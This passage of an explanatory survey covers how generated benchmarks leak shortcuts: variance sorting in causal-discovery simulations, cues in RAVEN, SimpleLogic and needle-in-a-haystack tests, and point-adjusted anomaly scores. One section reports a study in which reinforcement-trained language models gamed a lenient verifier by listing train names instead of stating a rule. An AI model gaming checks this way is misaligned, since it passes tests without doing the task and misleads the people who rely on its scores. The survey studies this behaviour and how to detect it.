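Here *E*<sup>*k*</sup> contains every pair of variables in which a path of *k* arrows leads from the first to the second. The function inc is 1 if the second variance is larger, ½ if the two are equal and 0 if it is smaller. The chain has three such pairs, and the variance rises in all of them, so *v* = 1. With X<sub>1</sub> in millimetres, the variance rises only from X<sub>2</sub> to X<sub>3</sub>, so *v* = 1/3. A value of 0.5 means sorting by variance does no better than chance.

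### The 2021 test

An early sign of this problem came from a 2019 competition on causal discovery in climate-like time series. Ordinary regression on the raw data beat purpose-built causal discovery algorithms because the size of the regression coefficients revealed the links.

Reisach and colleagues looked for the same kind of leak in the standard simulations. They generated graphs with 10, 30 and 50 variables, drew the weights uniformly from ±(0.5, 2) as earlier papers had done, and took 1,000 observations from each graph. Average varsortability was above 0.94 in every setting. Two thirds of these weights are larger than 1 in size, which is enough to make an effect vary more than its cause when no other path connects them. Noise adds enough variance to make the same true of many of the remaining pairs. If the cause has no causes of its own, the probability that its effect has the larger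 variance exceeds 93%.

The algorithms included NOTEARS (2018) and GOLEM (2020). Older methods search through possible graphs piece by piece. NOTEARS instead writes the graph as a matrix of weights *W* and expresses the ban on loops as a smooth constraint, tr(exp(*W*∘*W*)) − *d* = 0, which holds exactly when the graph has no loops. Here ∘ multiplies matrices entry by entry, and *d* is the number of variables. An optimiser can then adjust all the weights at once to minimise the squared prediction error. GOLEM maximises a likelihood instead. Its GOLEM-EV version assumes that all noise variances are equal, while GOLEM-NV lets them differ.

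Sorting by variance and the specialised algorithms both recovered graphs very close to the truth, even where there was no theoretical reason to expect it. When the noise is Gaussian with unknown and unequal variances, the data normally identify a graph only up to its *Markov equivalence class*, the set of graphs that imply the same independences. The chain X<sub>1</sub> → X<sub>2</sub> → X<sub>3</sub>, its reverse, and the fork in which X<sub>2</sub> causes both others form one such class, because all three imply that X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>3</sub> are independent once X<sub>2</sub> is known.

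The shortcut baseline, *sortnregress*, sorts the variables by variance and regresses each on all those before it, with a penalty that sets weak weights to zero. On raw data it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM. Reisach and colleagues then standardised every dataset, rescaling each variable to a variance of 1, which doesn't change the arrows of the graph. On the standardised data, the baseline did no better than a random ordering. NOTEARS, GOLEM-EV and a simple greedy search, which had all done excellently on raw data, did far worse, while GOLEM-NV improved.

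The greedy search adds one arrow at a time and has little in common with NOTEARS apart from scoring graphs by squared error, so the score is a more likely cause than the new style of optimisation. On standardised data, NOTEARS and GOLEM also failed to recover the Markov equivalence class, so their drop in performance was larger than the theoretical limit on finding directions can explain.

The leak also exists in non-linear simulations. Reisach and colleagues tested an even cruder method there, sorting variables by variance and drawing an arrow from each one to every later one. They scored it by *structural intervention distance*, which counts the pairs of variables for which a graph leads to a wrong prediction about an intervention. On one set of sparse random graphs, the crude method averaged 7.7 errors, compared with 27.9 for a random order. On denser graphs in which a few variables have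 most of the links, it averaged 7.6, compared with 59.5 for a random order.

There was little to exploit in a real dataset of 853 measurements of 11 signalling proteins, for which biologists agree on a graph with 17 arrows. Varsortability was 0.57, no algorithm dominated, and most did about as well as a random order or an empty graph. In separate simulations with ten variables, the variance-sorting baseline beat a random order only when varsortability exceeded 0.66.

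### How squared error favours the causal direction

The first two variables of the chain show the mechanism. A model with the arrow from X<sub>1</sub> to X<sub>2</sub> leaves unexplained all of X<sub>1</sub>'s variance (1) and the noise in X<sub>2</sub> (1), for a total squared error of 2. With the arrow reversed, the model leaves unexplained all of X<sub>2</sub>'s variance (3.25) and the part of X<sub>1</sub> that X<sub>2</sub> can't predict (0.31), for a total of 3.56. The true arrow has the lower error only because X<sub>2</sub> has the larger variance. After standardisation, both directions have a total error of 1.31.

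In larger graphs, the algorithms reach their answer step by step, so Reisach and colleagues also examined the gradients, which determine how each step changes the weights. NOTEARS and GOLEM start from an empty graph, where the gradient of the squared error is the same for an arrow and its reverse. After a small first step, the variables with larger variance still have more unexplained variation, and arrows into them reduce the error more. Because the graph cannot contain loops, the algorithms must drop one of each pair of opposing arrows, usually the one pointing at the variable with less variance. When variance rises along the causal order, this leaves the arrow that points in the causal direction.

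GOLEM-NV divides the pull on each arrow by the current error of the variable it points to. Its first step therefore favours arrows into low-variance variables, and on raw data those arrows usually point the wrong way. If this explanation is right, standardising should help GOLEM-NV, and it did. The improvement is stronger evidence for the explanation than the other algorithms' collapse, because an algorithm that was merely fragile under rescaling would not improve. But the improvement may have a second cause, since Reisach and colleagues also found that the penalty on extra arrows works better on standardised data.

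They conjecture that the first few steps largely determine the final graph. The argument is weakest for NOTEARS because its first step is large, and the unexplained variances may not keep their original order afterwards.

### Standardising is not enough

Standardising became common after 2021, but it removes only the differences in variance. In the chain, the correlation between X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> is 0.83 and the correlation between X<sub>2</sub> and X<sub>3</sub> is 0.94, whatever the units. Noise makes up a smaller share of each successive variable (100%, then 31%, then 12%), so neighbouring variables are more strongly correlated further down the chain. A method that orders the chain in the direction of rising correlations therefore finds the correct causal order.

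Reisach and colleagues tested this rule in 2021 on standardised chains with random weights from ±(0.5, 2). It picked the right direction for 73% of chains with three variables, 87% with five and 97% with ten, compared with 50% for guessing. With weights from ±(0.1, 0.9), it was right only about 56% of the time at every length, so the leak depends heavily on the range of weights, which most authors had chosen without much thought.

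Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023) extended the idea from chains to graphs of any shape in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*. Ideally, a method would sort variables by the share of their variance that their causes explain, but computing that share requires knowing the causes. They instead used *R*², the share of a variable's variance that all the other variables together explain. *R²-sortability* is the varsortability formula with *R*² in place of variance, and rescaling the variables doesn't change it.

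In the three-variable chain, the *R*² values are 0.69, 0.91 and 0.88. The middle variable has the highest value because it has neighbours on both sides, so two of the three pairs are in the right order. In a chain of ten such variables, only the last two are out of order, and R²-sortability is 44/45. Reisach and colleagues proved that, for random weights, *R*² at the end of the chain approaches 1 as the chain grows if the average logarithm of the weights' absolute values is positive and finite. For weights from ±(0.5, 2), that average is about 0.16.

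They also compared a second baseline, which sorts by *R*² and then regresses, with two established algorithms on 1,000 standardised datasets of 20 variables each. PC builds a graph from tests of conditional independence, and FGES searches greedily for the class of graphs with the best score. On graphs with randomly placed arrows, the baseline beat PC and matched or beat FGES when *R*²-sortability was close to 1. On graphs in which a few variables have most of the links, it beat both at all but the lowest values of *R*²-sortability. The weights were drawn from ±(0.5, 1), so the average logarithm of their absolute values is negative. This shows that the leak can be strong in a graph of 20 variables even when the condition for long chains is not met.

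### Repaired generators

*Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2024) proposes changing the generator instead of rescaling the finished data. Its method, the internally standardised structural causal model (iSCM), standardises each variable as soon as the generator has computed it, before the generator uses it to compute its effects. In the three-variable chain, X<sub>2</sub> then enters the formula for X<sub>3</sub> with a variance of 1 instead of 3.25. Both correlations become 0.83, the *R*² values become 0.69, 0.82 and 0.69, and R²-sortability is exactly 0.5.

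A chain is a favourable case for iSCM. In *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation*, Herman, Wahl and colleagues (2025) used random graphs to measure which patterns along the causal order remain in data from several repaired generators, and introduced another generator, UUMC. "Reverse" in the table means that the quantity tends to fall along the causal order.

| Generator | What it does | Order by variance | Order by *R*² |
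|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Draws weights from a fixed range, sets noise variance to 1 | Strong | Strong |
| IPA | Rescales each variable as if its causes were independent | Reverse on average | Reverse on average |
| 50-50 | Makes noise half of the variance of every variable that has causes | None | Reverse, as strong as the standard pattern |
| iSCM | Standardises each variable before its effects use it | None | Mildly reverse, more so in dense graphs |
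| DAG Onion | Draws uniformly from the joint distributions that fit the graph | Strongly reverse | Mild in sparse graphs, mildly reverse in dense ones |
| UUMC | Draws cause and noise shares from a ball, then rescales | None on average | Mildly reverse |

A method can exploit a reverse pattern as easily as a forward one by sorting in descending order. The minority vote on deceptive SAT formulas worked the same way.

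UUMC starts from what a realistic simulation should look like. For a variable with *n* direct causes, the generator picks a random point inside an *n*-dimensional ball of radius 1 and uses its coordinates as the weights. The noise variance is 1 minus the point's squared distance from the centre. Since the causes may be correlated, the generator then rescales everything to a variance of 1. A cause can therefore matter far more or far less than the noise, whereas in iSCM the weight stays between half and twice the noise's standard deviation.

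Herman and colleagues argue that the mild reverse pattern in UUMC is not a defect and that real data should show it too. Each effect of a variable carries information about it, so many effects together can predict it almost perfectly, whereas its causes can't predict its noise, however many there are. Variables with many effects, which tend to come early in the causal order, therefore tend to have higher *R*².

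How the algorithms compare depends on the generator. NOTEARS far outperformed most of its competitors on standard data but dropped sharply on all five alternatives. BOSS, a newer method that searches over variable orders, came close to NOTEARS on standard data and was the best algorithm on data without the variance pattern. Its lead was much smaller on UUMC data, because it did notably worse there than on the other four alternatives. PC did noticeably better on the 50-50 data than on the other earlier repairs, probably because the noise there neither hides a cause's effect nor almost vanishes.

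### Counting arrows or checking the order

The ranking also depends on how testers compare a graph with the truth. Structural Hamming distance counts the arrows one must add, delete or reverse to get the true graph. Structural intervention distance depends mainly on the causal order, because a graph with the right order and extra arrows can still predict the effects of interventions correctly. A causal graph of 20 variables can have at most 190 arrows. If the true graph has 40, a graph with all 190 in the right order has an intervention distance of zero but a Hamming distance of 150, while an empty graph has a Hamming distance of only 40.

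The crude variance sort in the non-linear test produced graphs of this kind, and Reisach and colleagues reported only its intervention distance. We can therefore learn a lot about the order from that result, but nothing about which variables are directly linked.

The two distances rank the methods differently on the protein data. In 2023, Reisach and colleagues averaged the figures over 30 random resamples of the measurements (lower is better).

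| Method | Intervention distance | Hamming distance |
|---|---|---|
| PC | 43.7 | 11.4 |
| Sort by variance, then regress | 45.1 | 15.5 |
| Sort by *R*², then regress | 48.1 | 14.4 |
| FGES | 48.4 | 12.8 |
| Random order, then regress | 52.6 | 16.2 |
| Empty graph | 53 | 17 |

Sorting by variance came second on one measure and fourth on the other. The results overlap considerably between resamples, so the exact ranks mean little. Part of PC's lead may also come from a rule that filled in its undecided arrows from the true graph. R²-sortability was high, at 0.82, but the R² baseline was mediocre. Varsortability was 0.65 this time instead of 0.57, which is still within the range where sorting by variance did no better than chance in the ten-variable simulations.

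Two other algorithms show a clearer reversal. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) compared FLOP, which searches for the graph with the best statistical score, with DirectLiNGAM, which uses non-Gaussian noise to find the causal order. On 50 random graphs with 50 variables each, FLOP was better by Hamming distance, but DirectLiNGAM was better on a measure similar to intervention distance, which counts wrong adjustments when someone uses the graph to estimate an effect. A biologist who wants a map of direct interactions and a doctor who wants to predict a drug's effect would choose different algorithms based on the same experiment.

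### Artefact or assumption?

The best case for using sortability comes from Kugler and colleagues, including Sebastian Weichwald, who also co-authored both papers on sortability. They ask why researchers should work to remove sortability from benchmarks when they could state it as an assumption and use it. Every method of causal discovery from observational data rests on assumptions that the data can't fully verify, and the field accepts some of these, such as equal noise variances, by convention. When varsortability is 1, sorting and regressing recovers the true graph given enough data, and assuming equal noise variances gives a similar guarantee.

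The argument has some force against the 2021 test, because standardising generally makes equal noise variances unequal and so can violate GOLEM-EV's stated assumption that they are equal. In the main experiment, however, the noise variances were unequal from the start. GOLEM-EV did well despite this, until standardisation removed the pattern in the variables' variances.

In an example from Kugler and colleagues, the usual way of drawing random graphs helped FLOP for a reason unrelated to variances. FLOP identifies only a Markov equivalence class, so they chose a graph from that class at random. On random graphs with 50 variables, the result was still better than DirectLiNGAM's by Hamming distance, even though the noise was non-Gaussian, as DirectLiNGAM requires. The equivalence classes of such graphs are often very small, so few arrows are left to chance. On chains of 50 variables, where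 each class contains 50 graphs, FLOP found the links but their directions were left to chance, and DirectLiNGAM did better. None of the repairs to the weights would have removed the advantage that random graphs gave FLOP.

They conjecture that designers can shift such artefacts but can't eliminate them. Their example is iSCM, which removes the variance pattern but tends to produce smaller weights, making some genuine links harder to distinguish from no link. FLOP did only slightly worse on iSCM data than on standard data, so using iSCM to remove a large leak still seems worthwhile, even if the conjecture is right.

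Herman and colleagues reject the idea that varsortability is a property of nature, partly because scientists choose which variables to model as well as which units to use. If a scientist leaves X<sub>1</sub> out of the chain, X<sub>2</sub> becomes the first variable, and its entire variance of 3.25 now counts as noise. X<sub>2</sub> still varies as much as before, because the physical system hasn't changed. A generator that gives variables with more ancestors a larger variance therefore ties a physical quantity to a modelling decision.

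There is little evidence from real data, and both sides cite the same paper, *Sortability of Time Series Data* (2024), which examined two datasets. One comes from the Causal Chamber, a physical device whose causal relations the experimenter controls, and has high varsortability and low R²-sortability. The other contains river-flow measurements, where the direction of flow gives the causal order, and is at the opposite extremes, with low varsortability and high R²-sortability. Kugler and colleagues take these results as evidence that sortability can be a real property of some data, while Herman and colleagues think they suggest that the uniform pattern in simulations is unrealistic.

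These readings are compatible because sortability can be a sound assumption for a particular dataset but a bad default for a benchmark if one system has the pattern and another has its opposite. The *R*² figures are less reliable than the variances because the measure for time series leaves out each variable's own past, and Herman and colleagues show that including it can reverse the pattern. *Sortability of Time Series Data* presents its explanations for the two datasets as hypotheses.

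Relying on varsortability requires a reason to believe, before seeing the graph, that effects vary more than causes in the units of the data. With such a reason, sorting by variance is a legitimate method. But the benchmark then measures a narrower capability, and there is little reason to use NOTEARS, because sorting and regressing does the same job and is much simpler.

### Simulated treatment effects

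The same dispute arises over methods that estimate how much a treatment helps different kinds of patients. Nobody can observe a patient both with and without the treatment, so testers simulate the outcomes. They choose one function to compute the outcome without treatment from the patient's characteristics, and another to compute the outcome with it. The true effect is the difference between the two outcomes.

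Some estimators fit separate functions for treated and untreated patients and subtract one from the other, while others estimate the difference directly. If the tester writes a complicated function for untreated patients and adds 2 to it for treated ones, the effect is a constant. This is much simpler than either function, so estimators that estimate it directly have an advantage. If the tester instead picks two unrelated functions, the difference is usually no simpler than the functions, and the advantage disappears.

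Curth, Svensson and colleagues (2021) found in *Really Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* (CATE is the conditional average treatment effect) that the simulated outcome functions in such benchmarks do favour particular estimators. Reisach and colleagues cite it when they ask that simulations for effect estimation also resemble real data. That resemblance is harder to check for effect estimation than for causal discovery. Biologists could at least agree on a graph for the 11 proteins, but no dataset records what would have happened to each patient under the other treatment.

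## How can a model solve generated reasoning tasks without the intended reasoning?

NOTEARS picked up the variance pattern because its designers chose squared error as its score, but a neural network can pick up a pattern without any such choice. Training pushes the network towards whatever predicts the stored answers, so if the length of a logic problem predicts them well, the network can learn to use length to predict the answers instead of deducing them.

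### Wrong options that point to the right one

RAVEN, a set of generated visual puzzles from 2019, imitates the matrix tests that psychologists use to measure human intelligence. Each puzzle shows a three-by-three grid of drawings with the last one missing, and the solver picks the missing drawing from eight options. The puzzles are meant to test whether the solver can work out the rules by which the drawings change along the rows.

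The generator chooses the rules and draws a grid that follows them, which determines the right answer. It then makes each wrong option by changing one attribute of the right one. Suppose the right answer in a simplified puzzle is a large black triangle, and the three wrong options are a small black triangle, a large white triangle and a large black square. Three of the four drawings are large, three are black and three are triangles, so a solver can find the right answer by combining the most common value of each attribute, without looking at the grid. The majority vote on planted SAT formulas worked in much the same way.

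Hu and colleagues exposed the pattern by training a network on the options alone. It did far better than the one in eight expected from guessing. Their repaired version, I-RAVEN, varies a few attributes and offers every combination of the old and new values. In the small example, the options would be large black, large white, small black and small white triangles. Each size and each colour then appears twice, so the vote is tied. On I-RAVEN, the options-only network did about as well as guessing.

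RAVEN-FAIR is a less complete fix. Its generator makes each new wrong option by changing an attribute of any option already in the set, so the other options no longer all have to resemble the right answer. But the right answer is in the set from the start, so it has more chances to be varied than options added later. If the generator picks among the existing options at random, it makes an average of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/7, or about 2.6, wrong options directly from the right answer. On average, only the first wrong option differs by one change from as many other options, so a method that sees only the options should still do slightly better than guessing.

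### Two samplers of the same logic problems

A better design could fix the wrong options in RAVEN, but in logic problems some of the cues come from logic itself. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studied a small class of problems called SimpleLogic. Each problem lists facts ("Alice is tired", "Alice is kind") and rules ("If tired and kind, then quiet", "If quiet, then sad"), then asks whether a statement such as "Alice is sad" follows. This example has a depth of 2 because it needs two rounds of applying the rules. SimpleLogic problems use 5 to 30 adjectives and have depths from 0 to 6.

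Zhang and colleagues tested BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. To show that it was large enough for the task, they first set its weights by hand so that each layer performed one round of deduction. This version solved every problem up to depth 10, so if a trained BERT fails, the cause is what it learned, not its size.

Zhang and colleagues generated the training problems by two methods. Rule-Priority (RP) randomly chooses how many adjectives, facts and rules to use, fills in the facts and rules at random, picks a query, and computes whether it follows. Label-Priority (LP) sets the answers before the rules. It arranges the adjectives in layers, marks each as true or false, and then writes rules that agree with these marks. Either method can produce any problem in the class. They trained BERT on problems from one method and tested it on new problems from both. They also trained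 it on a mixture of the two and tested it on LP\*, a variant of LP with more alternative proofs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Random guessing would score 50.

| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP | RP | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| RP | LP | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| LP | LP | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| LP | RP | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
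| RP and LP | RP and LP | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| RP and LP | LP\* | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

The rules of deduction are the same in every row, so a network that had learned the rules should do well in every row. Adding data from a second sampler to the training set did not fix the problem, because the network failed again when that sampler was changed slightly.

### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

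Adding a rule to a logic problem of this kind can add conclusions but never removes any, so a randomly chosen query is more likely to follow from a long list of rules than from a short one. In the RP data, the answer was "yes" for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and for 92.7% of those with 80. A method that only counts the rules and answers "yes" when there are more than 40 would beat guessing.

The same tendency appears in the LP data, but with a different curve, so a network that has learned how many rules make "yes" likely under one sampler will be misled by the other.

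To test whether BERT used the rule count as a cue, Zhang and colleagues discarded problems from a larger RP sample until "yes" and "no" were equally common at every rule count up to 80. The RP-trained network scored 88.3% on these balanced problems at depth 6, down from 95.5% on ordinary RP problems. They conclude that only reliance on the rule count can explain the drop, which is a little too strong. A second network, trained on the balanced data, also scored lower on the balanced problems than on ordinary ones (94.4% against 97.0%). The balanced problems therefore seem somewhat harder in themselves, and the rule count probably explains about 5 of the 7 points.

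Training on the balanced data also improved transfer to LP at depth 6, from 57.3% to 68.1%. This supports the explanation, but a network trained on LP reaches 99.0%, so most of the failure must have other causes.

A model may solve generated reasoning tasks by using cues that nobody would think to look for. *Deductive Logic in Language Models* (2025) describes a small two-layer network that learned to classify generated logic problems from about 37,000 examples, without seeing any worked derivations. This was surprising because a larger network had only memorised its training set. Further tests showed that the small network was counting the distinct literals in each problem, and the count happened to be one higher when the answer was "no".

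### Why designers cannot remove every cue

Balancing by discarding problems quickly becomes expensive. Suppose that a share *p* of the problems with a certain feature have the answer "yes", where *p* is more than half. The "no" problems make up 1 − *p* of the sample but have to make up half of the balanced set. To keep as many problems with that feature as before, the generator must produce

$$k=\frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

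times as many. Among RP problems with 15 facts, *p* is 0.908 and *k* is about 5.5. If the rules also have a typical average length, *p* is 0.975 and *k* is 20. If there are also exactly 58 rules, *p* rises to 0.991 and *k* to about 56. Each extra cue makes the answer more predictable and the exceptions rarer. Zhang and colleagues generated 5.6 million problems to balance the rule count alone up to 80, and estimated that going up to 110 would take about 56 million.

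No generator can remove every shortcut and keep the task, because the correct answer is computed from the problem and any partial version of that computation predicts it. A network that applies the rules only twice and answers "no" to everything it hasn't derived by then is right about every unprovable query and every query of depth 2 or less. Designers can only include enough deep problems that stopping early lowers accuracy substantially.

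Some of the other cues are easier to remove. *To See the Unseen* (2026) uses a sampler similar to RP but picks a true statement as the query with probability one half. If this choice doesn't depend on the facts and rules, the number of rules no longer predicts the answer, and neither does any other statistic of the facts and rules alone. The only problems that have to be discarded are those in which every statement is true or every one is false. Zhang and colleagues' claim that joint removal is infeasible therefore holds for their method of discarding problems but not for every method. Cues that involve the query remain, since a statement that appears in many rules is still more likely to be provable. Selecting problems by depth afterwards can also bring the old cues back.

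Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, deal with query cues by making matched pairs. They change a few facts or rules in a problem so that the answer flips, then make compensating changes that keep the counts nearly the same. Adding these new problems to their RP data reduced the answer's correlation with the number of rules from 0.277 to 0.019, and its correlation with the number of times the query appears from 0.431 to 0.078. They warn that a network may still find more complicated cues.

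Vompa and Tammet also found that the way earlier work balanced depth left a cue to the answer. For an unprovable query, earlier work defined depth as how far one must search backwards from the query before giving up. In random problems balanced this way, forward deduction from the facts usually ran out early when the answer was "no", so a problem whose rules kept producing new conclusions was probably a "yes". They balanced the number of rounds of forward deduction instead.

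They then trained small eight-layer networks on RP problems and tested them on LP problems. For problems no larger or deeper than those in training, training on matched pairs raised the accuracy of immediate answers by about 7 points on average, but only if the network also learned to write out derivations. Otherwise, the change was −0.6 points, with an uncertainty of nearly 8. Learning to write out derivations raised accuracy by about 19 points, so teaching the procedure improved transfer more than removing the cues did.

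This also limits how far the 2022 result applies today, because the network was trained on one generator and had to answer immediately. Vompa and Tammet note that recent open models deduce accurately when they write out their steps, although they are still less accurate when they answer immediately.

### Questions that repeat the hidden sentence

A cue in the wording can also help large language models on tests whose generators they may never have trained on. Long-context tests are the clearest example. In the best-known one, needle in a haystack, which Kamradt introduced in 2023, the model must answer a question about a sentence (the needle) hidden in a long unrelated text. If the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question is who lives next to the Semper Opera House, a search for the word "Semper" finds the answer in a text of any length.

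The needle-in-a-haystack test is a fair test of looking up an explicit fact, but a poor test of understanding a long document. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) argued that near-perfect needle scores may overestimate long-context ability, partly because the answer directly follows the keyword. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) added that a needle is easier to find because it is unrelated to the surrounding text.

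In *NoLiMa*, Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) removed the shared words. Their question about Yuki is which character has been to Dresden, so the model has to know that the opera house is there. A harder version replaces Dresden with the state of Saxony, which adds a second step. They measured the share of a question's words that also occur in the passage that answers it. It was 0.91 for the original needle test, 0.57 for the needle tasks in the later RULER suite, and 0.07 for NoLiMa.

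Modarressi and colleagues built the haystacks from short snippets of ten books and removed sentences that could distract from the needle or suggest a different answer. They placed 58 pairs of questions and needles at 26 positions in each of five haystacks, which gives 7,540 tests for each text length. At 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), ten of 12 models that accept at least 128,000 tokens scored less than half of what they scored on short texts. GPT-4o, the strongest, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

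They also put matching words back in for one model, Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives its percentage of correct answers.

| Question | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the needle's keyword | 98.3 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| One-step association | 84.1 | 73.2 | 56.2 |
| One-step, with four names to choose from | 98.7 | 97.4 | 93.1 |
| Two-step association | 57.4 | 42.7 | 25.9 |
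| Two-step, with four names to choose from | 96.3 | 94.6 | 87.2 |

The first two rows differ in more than shared words, because a question that repeats the keyword needs no knowledge of Dresden. The rows with names are more informative because they still require the association but let the model search the text for four names, one of which is in the needle. Lucky guesses can't explain the improvement. If the model knew 25.9% of the two-step answers and guessed the rest, it would score about 44%, not 87.2%. It evidently could make the association once it had found the needle, but had trouble finding the needle without a word to match.

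Misleading keyword matches lowered performance. Modarressi and colleagues inserted an irrelevant sentence containing the question's keyword and measured the longest text at which a model keeps 85% of its short-text score. For GPT-4o, that length fell from 8,000 tokens to 1,000.

Models that reason at length before answering did better, but on the ten hardest pairs OpenAI's o1 still fell from 99.9% on short texts to 31.1% at 32,000 tokens. All these scores are from models of 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may do much better. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) makes the test stricter by extending NoLiMa's texts to a million characters and requiring the model to cite the needle as evidence for its answer. Some of its texts contain a second needle that contradicts common knowledge, which separates models that use the text from those that answer from memory.

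### Learned cues and ready-made cues

The number of rules at which "yes" becomes the better bet is specific to the RP sampler, so a network can learn it only by training on RP problems and their answers. Word matching needs no such training, because language models already do it well and can apply it to the first needle test they meet. A network can learn RAVEN's vote from many puzzles, but a clever test-taker might also work it out by guessing how the wrong options were made.

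Keeping a generator out of the training data protects against cues that a model would have to learn from it, but only changing the questions helps against word matching.

Training on other checkable tasks can also teach a model to look for shortcuts in a new test. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models generated puzzles about trains. The model sees which trains go east and must find a rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". An automatic check accepts any output that labels the given trains correctly. Models in the GPT-5 family sometimes just listed the eastbound trains by name. Renaming the trains exposes this shortcut because only a real rule still works.

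Helff and colleagues found such lists only in models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checked answers. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral produced none. GPT-5-mini produced none at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the middle one and 84 at the highest. These models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues got stronger evidence from a controlled experiment, in which they trained two copies of the same base model, one with the lenient check and one with a check that renamed the trains. Only the first learned to produce outputs that passed the lenient check and failed after renaming. These results come from a single family of puzzles, and it is unknown how common such lists are elsewhere.

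### Training and testing on the same suite

Many generators that developers now use to test reasoning also supply training data. *TRON* (2026) lists Reasoning Gym, SynLogic, Enigmata and RLVE as text-based suites for reinforcement learning and adds 520 generators of visual tasks. *Reasoning Core* offers supervised training, reinforcement learning and evaluation through one interface. A model trained and tested on the same suite is in the same position as BERT on RP problems, which scored high on new instances but didn't do as well on problems from another sampler.

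Results on other tasks are better evidence of the intended reasoning than scores on the training generator. *REASONING GYM* reports that a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the library's algorithmic tasks improved from 23.8% to 52.9% on its algebra tasks. A cue found in only one generator can't explain that improvement, although conventions common to the whole library might explain part of it. The same base model, trained on the mathematical tasks, gained 9.7 points on MATH, an established benchmark outside the library. Its 0.5-point gain on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, was well within the margin of error, and a second model gained only 1.1 points on MATH.

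A model that masters a generated task may improve little on other tasks. In experiments for *Reasoning Core*, a model with 360 million parameters trained briefly on one Reasoning Gym task at a time. It reached at least 90% of the possible reward on 6 of 95 tasks, including graph colouring and propositional logic. But training on the tasks it mastered did not improve its results on other benchmarks more than training on those it partly learned. *Reasoning Core* suggests that the model may have mastered only a narrow range of outputs. The tasks may also have been too easy to teach it much, so the result is a reason to look for shortcuts but does not prove that the model used one.

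Using the same generator for training and testing also changes the effect of wrong labels. An audit in *Reasoning Core* found serious defects in 13 of 105 Reasoning Gym tasks and in nine SynLogic generators. One SynLogic generator evaluates repeated powers from left to right, so it would store 64 as the value of 2 \*\* 3 \*\* 2, while the usual convention gives 2<sup>9</sup>, or 512. A model trained on this generator can learn to answer 64 and get full marks, while a model that follows the usual convention is marked wrong. Another generator makes star-placement puzzles and, at its default setting, stores the same four positions as the answer to every puzzle. Two of those stars touch, which the rules forbid, so training on this generator rewards a model for repeating a fixed wrong answer. The auditors maintain a competing suite and didn't work blind, but they reproduced each defect by hand.

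Testers can report whether a model was trained on the generator used to test it, and they can add a second generator for the same task that the developer did not use. They would also have to show that the second generator's tasks are not simply harder. In SimpleLogic, the evidence for this was that the BERT with hand-set weights solved problems from both samplers, RP and LP. Equal scores on two generators would still not rule out a shortcut, because both can have the same regularity. RP and LP differ in almost every step, but in both, problems with more rules are more likely to have the answer "yes".

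## How does the scoring rule change what a shortcut is worth?

A regularity that two generators share may still have little effect on the scores, because the scoring rule determines how many points it is worth. In causal discovery, switching between two ways of counting errors in a graph reversed a ranking. In other fields, scoring rules have let random guesses beat trained detectors and given an agent more than a third of the marks for doing nothing.

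### Point adjustment in anomaly detection

An anomaly detector flags the points that look abnormal in a series of measurements, such as a spacecraft's telemetry. Testers compare its flags with the correct labels and usually report the F1 score. This is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged points that are anomalous) and recall (the share of anomalous points that the detector flags).

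Anomalies usually last for a while, so anomalous points form unbroken segments. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) reports that the default scoring method for years was *point adjustment*, which goes back to a 2018 paper by Xu and colleagues. If the detector flags any point in an anomalous segment, this rule counts every point in the segment as flagged. That makes some sense for an operator who needs only one alarm per fault.

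Suppose a tester plants five anomalous segments of 100 points each in a series of 10,000 points. A detector that flags 5% of all points at random finds about 25 of the 500 anomalous points and raises 475 false alarms. Its precision and recall are both 0.05, and so is its F1 score. But the probability that it misses all 100 points of a segment is only 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or 0.6%. Point adjustment therefore turns the 25 hits into about 497 and leaves the false alarms at 475:

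$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot 497}{2\cdot 497+475+3}\approx 0.68.$$

A guesser who flags only 2% of the points scores even higher, about 0.77. The gain comes entirely from the length of the segments. The table shows the 5% detector's scores for different arrangements of the same 500 anomalous points.

| Arrangement of the 500 anomalous points | F1 without adjustment | F1 with adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 500 segments of length 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
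| 50 segments of length 10 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| 5 segments of length 100 | 0.05 | 0.68 |

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, showed that random scores can reach the state of the art on the field's benchmarks under point adjustment. According to the summary of their comparison in *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024), the random score had the highest point-adjusted F1 of all the methods on most datasets, and the lowest ordinary F1.

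Even without point adjustment, Kim and colleagues also found, an untrained model did about as well as existing detectors. Flaws in the datasets may partly explain this. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (Wu and Keogh, 2020) argues that most of the individual series in popular datasets from Yahoo, NASA and others have at least one of four flaws, and that much of the apparent progress may be an illusion. *PaAno* (2026), which introduces a new detector, gives examples of such flaws, including labelled anomalies that look just like normal data and series whose anomalies occur only at the end, so that a method could score well by flagging the last few points.

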